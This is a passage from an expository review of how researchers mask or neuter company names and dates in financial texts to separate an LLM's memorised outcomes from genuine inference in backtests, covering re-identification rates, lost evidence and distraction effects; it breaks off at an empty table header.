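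Some tests described as entity neutering use only part of the loop. Lopez-Lira and colleagues adapted the masking and guessing instructions, but their published prompts include none for paraphrasing. Their high re-identification rates are therefore stronger evidence against masking than against the full loop.

They also tried a more abstract method, which they call "economic logic". GPT-4o described a headline's likely effect on the company without specifics, and the smaller GPT-4o mini then masked the description. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a sentence about a firm that could gain revenue by reaching new consumers. Hardly any of the original wording is left, but GPT-4o had the company's name when it predicted that the launch would help. If it had memorised how the launch turned out, that could shape the description, and masking wouldn't remove the influence. Paraphrasing carries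 a smaller risk of the same kind, since the paraphrasing model also receives the company's name.

### The argument in four premises

The case for drawing conclusions from these tests has four premises:

1. The obfuscated version hides the identity of the company and the period.
2. It keeps the evidence that the task requires.
3. A fall in accuracy therefore measures recall.
4. Accuracy that survives is therefore inference.

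If a model correctly guesses the company or date, the obfuscation has failed to hide it. A wrong guess proves less. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a guessing test covers only some of the routes to stored knowledge. A model that can't name Tarnbrook may still recognise a pandemic boom in outdoor goods and know that such booms later faded. They therefore require both failed guesses and a theoretical argument that no such route exists.

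The best way to check that obfuscation has left the evidence intact is to use data from after the training cutoff, where the model has no outcome to remember. If obfuscation lowers accuracy there too, it has removed something useful or made the text harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found such a loss in earnings calls. A simpler check is to give the obfuscated text to a human analyst and see whether they can still do the task.

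**Does a fall measure recall?** The equation from the previous section helps here. Recall settles a share r of the named answers, always correctly, and the model answers the rest with skill s. Suppose obfuscation eliminates recall but also changes the model's skill to s′. The fall in accuracy is then

r + (1 − r)s − s′ = r(1 − s) + (s − s′)

The first term comes from recall and the second from lost skill. If r is 40% and s is 60%, accuracy on the named version is 76%. If obfuscation leaves the evidence intact, accuracy on the obfuscated version is 60%, a fall of 16 points. The fall is much less than 40 points because the model would have got many of the recalled answers right anyway. But a model with no recall would show the same fall if obfuscation reduced its skill from 76% to 60%. So even if the first two premises hold, we can't calculate r from the fall without knowing s.

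A company's name can also make a model's judgement worse. Glasserman and Lin expected trading on headlines with the original company names to do better in the period before GPT-3.5's cutoff, but headlines with the names replaced earned higher returns. They reason that knowing the outcome could only have helped, so the model's general impressions of the companies must have hurt its judgement more than that knowledge helped. They call this harm the distraction effect.

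The difference between the original and neutered results is also commonly read as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg and his co-authors read it this way. Lost evidence would make that limit too high but still valid. Distraction can make it too low, because it lowers the original result. In Glasserman and Lin's test the difference was negative, which can't be an upper limit on a bias that they assume is positive. Recall that survives the obfuscation also makes the limit too low, because it raises both results and cancels out of the difference.

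Accuracy that remains after masking does not show that the model is reasoning if it can still identify the company. The model may also be using a rule that ignores the evidence. For example, a model that always answers "up" will be right more than half the time in a rising market, with or without masking. One way to check for such a rule is to reverse the figures in the notice and see whether the answer changes.

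The two conclusions don't depend equally on the first two premises. Concluding that surviving accuracy is inference requires the company's identity to be well hidden, but some evidence can be lost. A fall in accuracy can be attributed to the model's knowledge of the company only if the evidence is intact, though the disguise can be imperfect. Heavy masking is therefore better for demonstrating reasoning, and light masking for detecting memory.

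No single version of a text is likely to both hide the company and keep enough detail for a forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a smartphone maker that reported weak demand in China in late 2018. Those details make the news useful for a forecast, but they also point to Apple. Reducing the text to "a company reported weak demand" hides Apple but leaves little to base a forecast on.

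### When masking is valid

Lopez-Lira and colleagues reduce the requirements to two conditions. The first, future-invariance, is that the actual model θ and the counterfactual model θ(t) must give the same answer to the masked question. The second, detectable skill, is that accuracy on masked questions from before the cutoff must be significantly higher than a baseline, such as the score from always answering "up". If the baseline is 50%, a model that scores 55% needs to answer about 270 questions before the probability of doing that well by chance falls below one in twenty.

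The second condition is needed because poor performance on masked questions is ambiguous. If a model scores 50% on notices like the neutered one above, it may be unable to judge earnings news, or the masking may have removed figures that any analyst would need. A score well above the baseline rules out both explanations, but if the first condition fails, that score may come from memory.

A tester can partly resolve the ambiguity by running the named version on data from after the cutoff. If the model does well there, it has the ability, and the masking more likely caused the poor score.

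Future-invariance is harder to establish. Under Lopez-Lira and colleagues' definition, a model that identifies a masked company could still meet the condition, although they say that identification proves the condition fails. A model trained only on text up to October 2020 might also recognise Tarnbrook, and both models could then give the same answer. Their own appendix allows for this by describing tasks, such as predicting how markets react to earnings surprises, in which identifying the company might not change the answer. Identification is a good reason to distrust the answer because it shows that the model could reach a stored outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome affected the answer.

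Even valid masking may not test what the tester set out to test. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call masking *task-preserving* if the masked answer matches the one θ(t) would have given for the original, named text, in which case the result can stand in for an honest backtest. Otherwise the masking is only *capability-demonstrating*, meaning it shows that the model can handle masked questions of that kind. A good score on masked notices would show that a model can weigh strong sales against a plant fire, but not what an investor would have earned by giving the model the original notice in October 2020, when the name and the season could have changed its answer.

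### Similar tests in linguistics and code

Researchers use the same idea outside finance. LINGOLY-TOO (2025), a set of puzzles from linguistics competitions, systematically rewrites the spelling of real languages. The puzzles can still be solved from their grammatical patterns, but a model that has seen the language is less likely to recognise the words.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed the variables, functions and classes in computer programs without changing what the programs do. Unlike masked financial texts, the two versions of a program can be run to confirm that they behave identically. When models had to predict a program's output, the share of correct first answers fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. Le and colleagues attribute this to memorised naming patterns. But some of the new names were strings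 of easily confused characters, and others were misleading, such as "compute_max" for a function that adds. Part of the fall may therefore have occurred because the new names made the programs harder to follow, even though their logic was unchanged.

Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, reversed the logic by damaging programming problems with typing errors, deleted words and cut-off endings until little of the question was left. Twenty problems were old and almost certainly in the training data, and twenty came out after the release of all five models tested. On a noise scale from 0 to 1, accuracy halved at 0.29 for the new problems and at 0.70 for the old ones. Above 0.7, the models solved none of the new problems in 900 attempts, but they solved the old ones 122 times. Four researchers who looked at samples judged the problems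 impossible to understand above 0.5.

If a model stays accurate in this test, that is a sign of memory, because the noise destroys the evidence but leaves traces by which the model can recognise the problem. In an obfuscation test, continued accuracy is supposed to be a sign of inference, because the masking removes identifying details and keeps the evidence. But heavy masking can remove evidence too, which makes a financial text more like the noisy problems than its author intended. If a model still predicts Tarnbrook's share price correctly from a version of the notice without any sales figures or mention of the fire, its accuracy probably comes from something other than the notice.

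## Whether the model can still identify the company and the date

Published re-identification rates for obfuscated financial texts range from almost zero to 100%. The lowest rate comes from Engelberg and colleagues, who applied entity neutering to more than 500,000 financial news articles. ChatGPT and other models then identified the right company no more often than chance. The procedure keeps rewriting a text until a model fails to recognise the company, which partly guarantees that model's failure, so the other models' failure is better evidence that the obfuscation works.

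### Masked earnings calls

Lopez-Lira and colleagues got very different results with earnings calls, in which managers present a company's quarterly performance to investors. They masked the names, numbers, places and dates in chief executives' opening statements from 2006 to September 2023, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company, quarter and year.

One statement came from Ethan Allen, an American furniture maker. In the masked version, sales "were up number a%", a large order came from an unnamed place, and production problems were partly due to political events in another. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen and the date as the first quarter of 2018. The surviving clues included a wholesale business, a retail division and "design centers", which is Ethan Allen's term for its shops. A change in tax law had also raised the company's earnings, which fits the American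 tax overhaul of December 2017.

The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers were right for three technology companies and for companies in general, sorted by size.

| Calls from | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Meta | 100% | 73% | 2% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Large companies | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Medium companies | 41% | 40% | 7% |
| Small companies | 31% | 33% | 6% |

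For Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tesla, GPT-4o named the company in 85% to 94% of calls.

GPT-4o could probably date many more calls than the last column suggests. It got the year right for 73% of Meta's calls, so guessing the quarter at random should have produced about 18% in the last column, not 2%. A mismatch of labels would explain this. Companies hold a call some weeks after the quarter ends, so Meta discussed the fourth quarter of 2017 in the first quarter of 2018. If the model gave one of these quarters and the researchers' records gave the other, every answer would be off by a quarter, and one in four would also have the wrong year. Apple's financial year starts about three months before the calendar year, so the two labels coincide, and the model scored 93% on Apple's calls.

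### Headlines, in groups and alone

Headlines contain fewer clues. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked headlines about American companies and gave them to GPT-4o in groups of at least ten, each covering one company for one month. For months before the cutoff, GPT-4o identified the company in 21% of the groups. The rate was 56% for the largest tenth of companies and 70% for the seven technology giants. It identified the year correctly for 20% of the groups overall and 50% of those from 2022 and 2023. The higher rate for those two years may partly reflect a tendency to guess recent dates, since its guesses over the whole period were on average three years too late.

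Single headlines revealed much less. For the largest companies, GPT-4o was right 7.5% of the time, which the researchers note is more than five times the 1.4% expected from picking among the 71 companies at random. But always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the model may have gained very little from the masked text. For the smallest companies, it was right 0.6% of the time.

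The researchers also report that identification from single headlines was close to random or worse after the training cutoff, which they interpret as a sign that the model had not seen the later news. But the rate for the largest companies fell only from 7.5% to 6.9%, while the random benchmark rose from 1.4% to 7.1% because the later sample contained only 14 companies. Identification from grouped headlines rose from 21% before the cutoff to 29% after it, although the later figure comes from only 133 groups. GPT-4o therefore seems to have worked out the companies from clues, without needing to have read the headlines in training. Recall is involved only if the model then uses what it knows about the company.

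Identification rates are similarly stable under the "economic logic" method, which replaces a headline with an abstract description of its likely effect. GPT-4o named Apple for 46% of Apple's descriptions before the cutoff and 39% after it. For Nvidia, the rates were 0.6% and 5.9%. Apple's high rates may also come from a habit of guessing Apple. Ruling this out would require knowing how often GPT-4o answered "Apple" when the news was about another company.

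### The same calls under two methods

Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of obfuscation on the same earnings calls. GPT-4o mini identified 66.9% of the companies by name and 53.9% by ticker after entity recognition had replaced names, dates and amounts with placeholders. After the full neutering loop, it named 9.0%. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it must have recognised the companies from what it already knew about their businesses.

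The 9.0% figure probably makes neutering look more effective than it is. GPT-4o mini appears to have run the identity check inside the loop as well. If so, the loop had already selected texts that this model failed to identify.

The model also dated calls to within a week only 6.0% of the time after entity recognition and 2.8% of the time after neutering. But a model whose training text ends in October 2023 is unlikely to guess a date in 2024, whatever the call contains, so these low rates don't show that either method would hide the date of an older call.

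### Newer models

Recent models also identify many masked companies. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, masked the tickers and the names of companies and people in 327 complete earnings calls. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the exact ticker for 66% of the calls, and the ticker did not remain in the text of any of those calls. Under a looser rule that accepted the first word of the company's name, the model identified 75% of the companies, and a version with a third as many parameters identified 54%.

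They then deleted every capitalised word, every number and every year, and the larger model still identified 63% by the looser rule. It may have recognised some of the transcripts from memory, since they come from public collections and are older than the model. Deleting words leaves the surrounding phrases in place, and a model that had seen the transcript might recognise them. Paraphrasing is meant to prevent this, but this test did not include it.

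*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice test with 400 masked descriptions of a company's news and market situation from the third quarter of 2025. For each description, models had to pick the company from four in the same sector and size group. Commercial models released in October 2026 chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases. Laya, an open model released a month earlier, was correct in 32%.

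The baseline for this test is 28%, the score a guesser would achieve by considering only how much news each candidate usually gets. Blind guessing would score 25%. The researchers lowered the baseline by choosing wrong candidates with similar amounts of news; with random ones, it would have been 36%. If a model recognises a share k of the companies and scores 28% on the rest, its total score is k + 0.28(1 − k). By this formula, the commercial models recognised roughly 47% to 64% of the companies, and Laya about 6%.

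These results all concern text, and masked price data seem to reveal much less. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), the ten models that tried to identify shares from such data did only slightly better than chance.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many clues the model gets. An earnings call describes products, divisions, customers and setbacks, and few companies share the whole combination. A masked headline about a new finance director could fit thousands of companies, but grouping headlines restores some of the lost detail. If one headline in twenty identifies the company, and the headlines are independent, a group of ten will identify it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Testing single headlines for leaks therefore doesn't show how often the model could identify the company in a backtest that uses a month of headlines at once.

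Company size also affects how often models identify the company, as it did for remembered share prices. This could explain why some of the results seem to conflict. A collection of 500,000 articles probably covers many little-known companies, so a model could often recognise a few famous ones and still score close to chance on average.

Neutering worked much better for Wu and colleagues than for Lopez-Lira and colleagues, for two likely reasons. Lopez-Lira and colleagues seem to have left out the paraphrasing step, and they used GPT-4o as the guesser, a stronger model than the GPT-4o mini used by Wu and colleagues. Length and size can't explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues used whole transcripts, which averaged about 9,500 tokens (words or word-pieces), while Lopez-Lira and colleagues used only the opening statements. Testing GPT-4o, or a model from 2026, on fully neutered calls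 would help to separate the two explanations.

### What a small leak does to a result

Even a 9% identification rate can distort a backtest. Suppose a model recognises 9% of the masked companies and predicts the direction of their shares with 85% accuracy. That is about how well GPT-4o recalled the monthly direction of the seven technology giants' shares when Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it the ticker and the date (86% on average). On the other 91% of cases, the model has an accuracy of 52%. Its overall accuracy is

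0.09 × 0.85 + 0.91 × 0.52 ≈ 0.55

The leak raises the score from 52% to 55%. Tossing a coin would score 50%, so three of the five points of apparent skill come from memory. The higher score is also much easier to mistake for a real finding, because a tester would need only about 270 questions before it became unlikely to be luck, by the usual one-in-twenty standard, compared with about 1,700 for a score of 52%. If the model recognised 66% of the companies, as GPT-4o did with large companies' calls, its overall accuracy would be 74%.

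The 85% figure is pessimistic, because recalling what a share did in a particular month requires knowing the date as well as the company. If the model can identify both in only 2.8% of cases, its overall accuracy is just under 53%.

A model may also recognise a company without using what it has stored about it. Dehkordi and colleagues restored the names for the commercial model that had recognised the most companies, and its predictions of returns did not improve. Laya recognised hardly any companies, but its readings of the news, like those of the commercial models, matched the overnight price move and not the move after the market opened. The researchers say that neither result is a test of memorisation, but both suggest that recognising a company often yields much less than 85% accuracy.

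### Influence without a name

The calculation assumes that a model can use memorised outcomes only for companies it can name. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject this assumption, because a model that cannot name a company may still be able to use what it has memorised about the industry or the wider economy.

A masked statement from early 2023 might describe an American bank whose long-dated bonds have lost value and whose deposits mostly exceed the insured limit. Many banks fitted this description to some degree, so a model could easily name the wrong one. But Silicon Valley Bank and others failed that spring, and the shares of many similar banks fell sharply. A model that has learned this can predict that the shares will fall without identifying the bank. The guessing test records only a wrong answer, even if the model spread its probability over ten banks and nearly all of their shares fell.

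The researchers' evidence for this kind of leak is weaker than they suggest. They asked GPT-4o to sort the "economic logic" descriptions into five broad industries. They highlight its 62% accuracy on descriptions of consumer companies, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the other four industries, it was right between 6% and 21% of the time. Its accuracy over all the descriptions was 25%, while always answering "other" would have scored 52%. The model may have scored well on consumer companies only because it answered "consumer" too often.

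But the objection doesn't depend on that test. A statement about deposits and bond losses obviously comes from a bank, and masking can't hide that without making the statement useless. Lopez-Lira and colleagues require a theoretical argument in addition to failed guesses, and that argument is therefore hard to make for a whole earnings call.

Knowing what happened to all banks that spring is a great advantage if the model has to say whether a bank's share rose or fell, but it helps much less if the model has to say whether the share did better than other banks' shares. Dehkordi and colleagues subtract the market's and the sector's returns before scoring predictions, which removes much of what a model could gain from knowing only the sector and the period.

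### Stronger guessers and dropped cases

Failed guesses are stronger evidence that the obfuscation worked when a more capable model makes them. A tester who relied on the smaller Qwen model would have missed more than a quarter of the companies that the larger one identified. The guesser should be at least as capable as the model in the backtest and see exactly the same input. It should also choose from a list of candidates, because a model that can't produce a name may still recognise it.

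*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) considers AI agents as attackers on anonymised text. For a backtest, an agent that can search the web is a very demanding test. If it fails to find the company, that is strong evidence that the text hides the name, but the model in the backtest may be unable to identify the company from memory even when the agent succeeds.

Researchers can also drop every case the guesser identifies and analyse the rest. This removes the most obvious leaks, but the bank statement would stay in the sample because the model named the wrong bank. For this reason, Lopez-Lira and colleagues reject dropping cases as a solution.

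Dropping the cases that the model identifies also changes the sample. Efe and colleagues studied whether earnings calls give warning of a restatement, a correction to accounts a company has already published. They matched each of 109 calls that preceded a restatement with two calls from companies that made none. Qwen3.5-27B gave the exact ticker for 57% of the calls that preceded a restatement and 71% of the others. If the researchers had dropped every call it identified, the share of restating companies would have risen from 33% to about 43%, and the remaining companies would probably have been less well known.

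Excluding the cases that the model recognises may leave little data. The researchers measured how often the model rated the restating company as riskier than a matched one, with 0.5 being chance. It scored 0.69 on the 70 matched sets in which it recognised the restating company and at least one of the others. It failed to recognise the restating company and at least one of the others in only 13 sets. It scored 0.73 on those, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.50 to 0.92, is too wide to show whether recognition had helped.

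The researchers also ran a check on the whole sample, in which they gave Qwen only the company's name and the date of the call and asked the same question about a restatement. It scored 0.651, compared with 0.665 when it read the full masked transcript. A model that recognised the company and roughly dated the call could therefore have done nearly as well without using anything the managers said. The transcript may still have contributed something, because two sets of ratings can be equally accurate but right about different companies. When the researchers combined the name-only rating with public information about the companies, adding the transcript rating raised the score by 0.06 (interval −0.01 to 0.13).

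## What is lost when names and numbers are removed

Obfuscation can also fail by removing evidence that the model needs. If the model then does worse, a tester may wrongly conclude that it had been relying on memory. However, the early results suggested that a model judges the news better without names.

### Headlines that did better without names

Glasserman and Lin ran their comparison on two collections of headlines. One, which they gathered from the web, covered 6,723 companies of all sizes. The other came from Thomson Reuters and covered 678 companies in the S&P 500. GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021, so headlines from January 2015 to that month fall before the cutoff, and those from October 2021 to December 2022 fall after it.

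The simulated strategy bought shares in every company with good news and sold short (bet on a fall in) the shares of every company with bad news. It put equal amounts into each company and held the positions for about a day. The simulation left out trading costs because the aim was only to compare the two versions. The table gives the average daily return in basis points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no real effect.

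| Companies | Period | Named | Obfuscated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| All sizes | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| S&P 500 | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| S&P 500 | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

The before-cutoff advantage for the S&P 500 is 3.10 basis points, the difference between the means. The paper's text mistakenly gives it as 4.37, which is the difference between the standard deviations.

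Glasserman and Lin attribute the better results without names to the distraction effect, in which a model's general impression of a company impairs the model's judgement. In one example, a headline reported Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan, another drug maker, for $160 billion. With the name shown, GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan's shares because of debt and integration problems. With the name hidden, it rated the news good, and the shares rose 6%. The deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%.

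In this example, GPT-3.5 had probably learned about the collapse in training, so its wrong answer about the next day could reflect a correct memory of the next six months. Such a memory would have hurt the forecast because the remembered outcome came too late to matter for a one-day trade. Glasserman and Lin count such cases as distraction because they reserve "look-ahead bias" for specific knowledge of what happened immediately after the headline. Their result therefore shows that GPT-3.5's knowledge of the companies did more harm than good in one-day trades, but not that memory had little influence on the model.

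They also suggest that names make the model overconfident. On S&P 500 headlines from before the cutoff, trades lost an average of 138 basis points when GPT-3.5 was wrong with the name and neutral without it, compared with 91 when it was wrong without the name and neutral with it. But names also led to correct trades that the model would otherwise have passed up. These were slightly more common than the wrong ones (5.2% of headlines against 5.0%) and gained an average of 141 basis points. The gains and losses nearly cancel, so this kind of overconfidence explains little of the difference.

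Removing company names can also remove useful information. After the cutoff, bets against companies of all sizes earned 22.99 basis points a day with names and 10.02 without (p = 0.075). Short sellers have to borrow shares, and those of small companies are often hard to borrow, so bad news may move their prices less. Glasserman and Lin suggest that a model may have learned which companies respond weakly to bad news.

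Later evidence shows that memory can also improve forecasts. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's judgements of headlines predicted the next day's return better for companies and dates where the model seemed to remember the price move. That advantage disappeared for headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff. This is compatible with the earlier finding on GPT-3.5, because Llama-3.3-70B is newer and may have remembered more next-day price moves.

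*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) directly measures how a company's name affects a model's judgement. Seven models rate passages from Japanese companies' financial results on a scale from 1 to 5, with and without the company's name in the instructions. The company-specific bias is the rating with the name minus the rating without it, so a passage rated 4 with the name and 3 without has a bias of +1. This measures how much the name changes a rating, but not whether the change makes the rating more accurate. The models may also be able to identify the company when the instructions omit its name, since the sample passage printed in the paper mentions the Nissan Group.

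### When a name is evidence

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a company announces that it will lay off 10,000 employees. This suggests worsening troubles if the company is a struggling retailer, but may be a sign of good cost control if it is a highly profitable technology company. Once placeholders replace the names and numbers, both companies' announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", and a model can no longer tell them apart.

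They turn this idea into a simple model. Let R be the score that a language model gives to the named version of a document, such as the probability of a credit downgrade, and A its score for the obfuscated version. Both are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between them is ρ, then

A = ρR + u

where u is the part of A that is unrelated to R. The researchers also assume that A contains no information about the outcome Y beyond what is in R, so that

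Y = μ + βR + ε

where μ is a constant and ε is whatever the score fails to predict. Under this assumption, u is pure noise. A document whose obfuscated score is one standard deviation above average will, on average, have a named score only ρ standard deviations above average. The expected change in the outcome is therefore ρβ instead of β. If a regression includes both scores, the named score should get the whole coefficient β and the obfuscated score should get zero.

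To test this, Wu and colleagues used 2,488 earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, after the training cutoff of GPT-4o mini. The model estimated the probability that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within twelve months. It could not have learned of these downgrades in training, so remembered outcomes cannot explain any advantage of the named version. The regressions control for the company's finances, its industry and the quarter.

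| Version of the call | Coefficient alone | Standard error | Coefficient alongside the named score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0.061 | 0.011 | |
| Placeholders | 0.047 | 0.010 | −0.012 |
| Neutered | 0.049 | 0.010 | −0.007 |

The first coefficient means that a named score one standard deviation higher is associated with a 6.1-percentage-point higher chance of a downgrade. In regressions that included both a named and an obfuscated score, the named score's coefficient was still about 0.07, while the obfuscated score's was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both kinds of obfuscation therefore removed information useful for predicting downgrades, without adding any detectable new information.

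The sizes of the coefficients are also consistent with the model. The correlation between the named and obfuscated scores is about 0.90, so the model predicts a coefficient of 0.90 × 0.061 ≈ 0.055. The two observed coefficients are lower by 0.006 and 0.008, less than one standard error, so the data don't contradict the prediction. But the standard errors of separate estimates are only a rough guide here, because all the estimates come from the same calls.

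A better check allows for the controls, because the correlation of 0.90 is between the complete scores, while the regressions use only the variation that finances, industry and quarter don't explain. Let k be the average rise in the named score that goes with a one-unit rise in the obfuscated score within that variation. Algebraically, the obfuscated score's coefficient alone equals its coefficient in the joint regression plus k times the named score's joint coefficient. For placeholders, 0.047 = −0.012 + 0.073k, so k is about 0.81. The model then predicts 0.81 × 0.061 ≈ 0.049, close to the observed 0.047. For the neutered calls, the same steps predict 0.050, close to the observed 0.049. Obfuscation therefore reduced the score's predictive slope by about a fifth in this task, twice what the correlation alone suggests.

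The loss was larger for o3-mini, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, whose coefficient fell by a third, from 0.070 to 0.046. It was smaller in a test that compared GPT-4o mini's sentiment ratings of 7,352 calls with each share's return as the market reacted. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a return 2.49 percentage points higher when the model rated the original text, and 2.33 points higher when it rated either kind of obfuscated text. For short news headlines, the figures were 0.439 and 0.432, even though names, numbers and other entities made up 38% of the text.

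For returns, the model's main assumption fails. The correlation between the named and placeholder sentiment scores was 0.86, which predicts a coefficient of about 2.15, well below the observed 2.33. In the regression with both scores, the placeholder score also had a significant coefficient of 0.775, so it contained something the named score lacked. The names may have distracted the model, as Glasserman and Lin found with headlines. The two scores may also be noisy measures of the same call, in which case they would predict better together than either would alone, even if the names do no harm.

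### Which details matter

Wu and colleagues then restored one category of detail at a time and measured how well the downgrade score recovered. Restoring only the numbers, including dates, raised the coefficient from 0.047 to 0.058. Restoring only the names of companies, other organisations and people had the same effect. Restoring only places raised it to 0.049, and restoring only the remaining details, such as products, to 0.051. These differences are no larger than one standard error. The categories also differ greatly in size, with about 325 numbers and 197 names in an average call but only 31 places and 18 other items.

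Restoring numbers gives the model evidence that was in the call. A company's name contains no facts about credit risk, so restoring it helps only if the model already knows something about the company. For a call in 2024, this knowledge is legitimate because it comes from text written before the call. In a backtest of 2015, the name would also bring in what the model learned about 2016 and later. In older data, then, part of what Wu and colleagues call information loss can't be separated from the memory that obfuscation is meant to remove. A tester who wants to reduce the loss should start with the numbers, for example by rescaling them instead of deleting them.

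The researchers also examined what the model does differently once the details are removed. They had GPT-4o mini score each call on ten factors that S&P considers in its ratings, such as liquidity and competitive position, and support each score with an exact quotation. Comparing the quotations shows two kinds of change. In evidence displacement, the model drops a reason or supports it with a different passage. In interpretive distortion, it cites the same passage but draws a different conclusion about the risk.

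Obfuscation reduced the total number of reasons by less than 4%, but it changed many of the quotations. For competitive position, only 34% of the original quotations remained with placeholders and 30% after neutering. The scores also tended to rise, which means the model was more pessimistic about companies it couldn't recognise. With placeholders, scores for factors such as liquidity rose by three to four points out of 100.

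To divide the loss between the two changes, Wu and colleagues built two hybrid scores. One used the new passages but kept the original scores for passages cited in both versions, and the other kept the original passages but used the new scores for the shared ones. They measured how much each change reduced the regression's accuracy and averaged the results over the two possible orders of making the changes. Under both methods, displacement (the change in passages) accounted for about 41% of the loss and distortion (the change in scores) for 59%.

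These percentages are uncertain because they divide up a very small loss. Adjusted R², the share of variation the regression explains after accounting for the number of variables, fell only from 0.226 to 0.218. The displacement share may also be too high, because a model might choose different quotations even if it read the same unaltered call twice, and because neutering rewords passages, which makes shared ones harder to match. The evidence for distortion is stronger. When both versions cited the same passage, the score from the named text predicted downgrades, and adding the score from the obfuscated text did not improve the prediction.

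### The anonymization gap

The loss varies from one document to another, and Wu and colleagues propose a measure of it that requires no outcome data:

Gap = |A/ρ − R|

Dividing A by ρ reverses the average shrinkage, so what remains is the disagreement specific to that document. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a call has a named score of 1 and an obfuscated score of 0.45. Then A/ρ is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. If the disagreement is random noise, the predictive slope of the obfuscated score at a gap of g is

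b(g) = β / [ρ(1 + g²)]

so the slope at a gap of 1 is half the slope at a gap of 0. The downgrade data show the expected pattern. Where the gap was one standard deviation larger, the slope was about 37% smaller for placeholders and 24% smaller for neutered calls, and the weakening also appeared in the after-cutoff calls alone.

A tester can use the gap to find documents that obfuscation may have damaged, but not to tell which version the model judged more accurately. The Allergan headline would have a large gap, even though the obfuscated version led to the correct trade. In data from before the cutoff, the model's memory of the outcome can also move the named score and widen the gap.

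### Is the difference an upper bound on bias?

Engelberg and colleagues, who developed entity neutering, see much less of a problem. According to the abstract for a talk by Mullins, a co-author, the sentiment of original and neutered news articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns similarly well for articles whose company the models could not identify. The abstract concludes that neutering preserves meaning and that any remaining difference in predictive power is an upper bound on look-ahead bias.

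High agreement between named and obfuscated answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers can still lead to different returns. In Glasserman and Lin's S&P 500 headlines from before the cutoff, the answers also agreed 87% of the time, yet trading on the obfuscated headlines earned 29% more. Most of the agreement came from headlines that the model called neutral in both versions, which a strategy doesn't trade on. The similar return predictability supports Engelberg and colleagues better than the agreement does, because backtesters care about returns.

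Whether the difference is an upper bound depends on what goes into it. If obfuscation removes all recall, the difference D between the named and obfuscated results is

D = B + L − H

where B is the benefit of recall, L the cost of lost evidence and H the harm from distraction. D is at least as large as B only if L is at least as large as H.

Wu and colleagues' results show that D can be well above the true bias. For downgrades after the cutoff, which the model could not have remembered, the named score's slope was still 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than the slopes of the obfuscated scores. Distraction can also make D too low, so a small positive D may hide a large bias. If recall raises the named score by 5 points, distraction lowers it by 6 and lost evidence lowers the obfuscated score by 2, D is only 1 point. A tester could use D as an upper bound on the bias only after showing that distraction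 lowers the named score by no more than lost evidence lowers the obfuscated one.

### Comparing across the cutoff as well

An alternative is to compare the named version's results before and after the model's training cutoff. Wu and colleagues added calls from November 2022 to October 2023, before GPT-4o mini's cutoff, and kept only companies with calls in both periods. If the model remembered downgrades, its named score should have predicted them better in the earlier period. The score's slope was instead 0.005 lower in that period, with a standard error of 0.016. This shows no sign of recall, but it does not rule out an increase of up to about 0.027, nearly half the slope. Because many of the twelve-month forecasts also extended past the cutoff, into months the model could not have known about, the researchers repeated the test with three-month forecasts and again found no sign of recall.

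For returns, the slope of the named score was significantly lower before the cutoff, by 0.553, which helpful recall cannot explain. The link between what managers say and how the market reacts had probably changed between the two periods, so Wu and colleagues draw no conclusion about recall from this comparison.

A four-cell design deals with such changes by running both versions in both periods. Here is an invented example:

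| Accuracy | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named | 72% | 60% |
| Obfuscated | 62% | 56% |
| Gap | 10 points | 4 points |

The 4-point gap after the cutoff can't come from remembered outcomes, so it estimates the net effect of hiding the identity, which is the points lost by removing evidence minus the points gained by removing distraction. If this effect was the same before the cutoff, it explains 4 points of the earlier 10-point gap, and recall explains the other 6. The later period may have been harder to predict, but that would lower both versions' scores and leave the gap between them unchanged.

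Recall added 6 points to accuracy, but the model recalled more than 6% of the answers, because about two thirds of the answers it recalled would have been right anyway. Without recall, it would have scored 62 + 4 = 66% on the named version. If it correctly recalled a share r of the answers and was right on 66% of the rest, then 0.72 = r + 0.66(1 − r), so r is about 18%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The data from after the cutoff must contain no outcomes that the model has seen. Apart from its effect on recall, hiding the identity must lower accuracy by the same amount in both periods. If it lowered accuracy by 7 points in the earlier period, perhaps because the texts relied more on names and numbers, recall added only 3. Obfuscation must also remove all recall, or the estimate will be too low. Finally, a loss of 4 points must mean the same at different levels of accuracy,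 which is doubtful near 50% or 100%.

Wu and colleagues report coefficients for earnings calls in all four cells. The table shows them in percentage points per standard deviation of the score. The last column is the gap before the cutoff minus the gap after it.

| Outcome and method | Named, before | Obfuscated, before | Named, after | Obfuscated, after | Difference between gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
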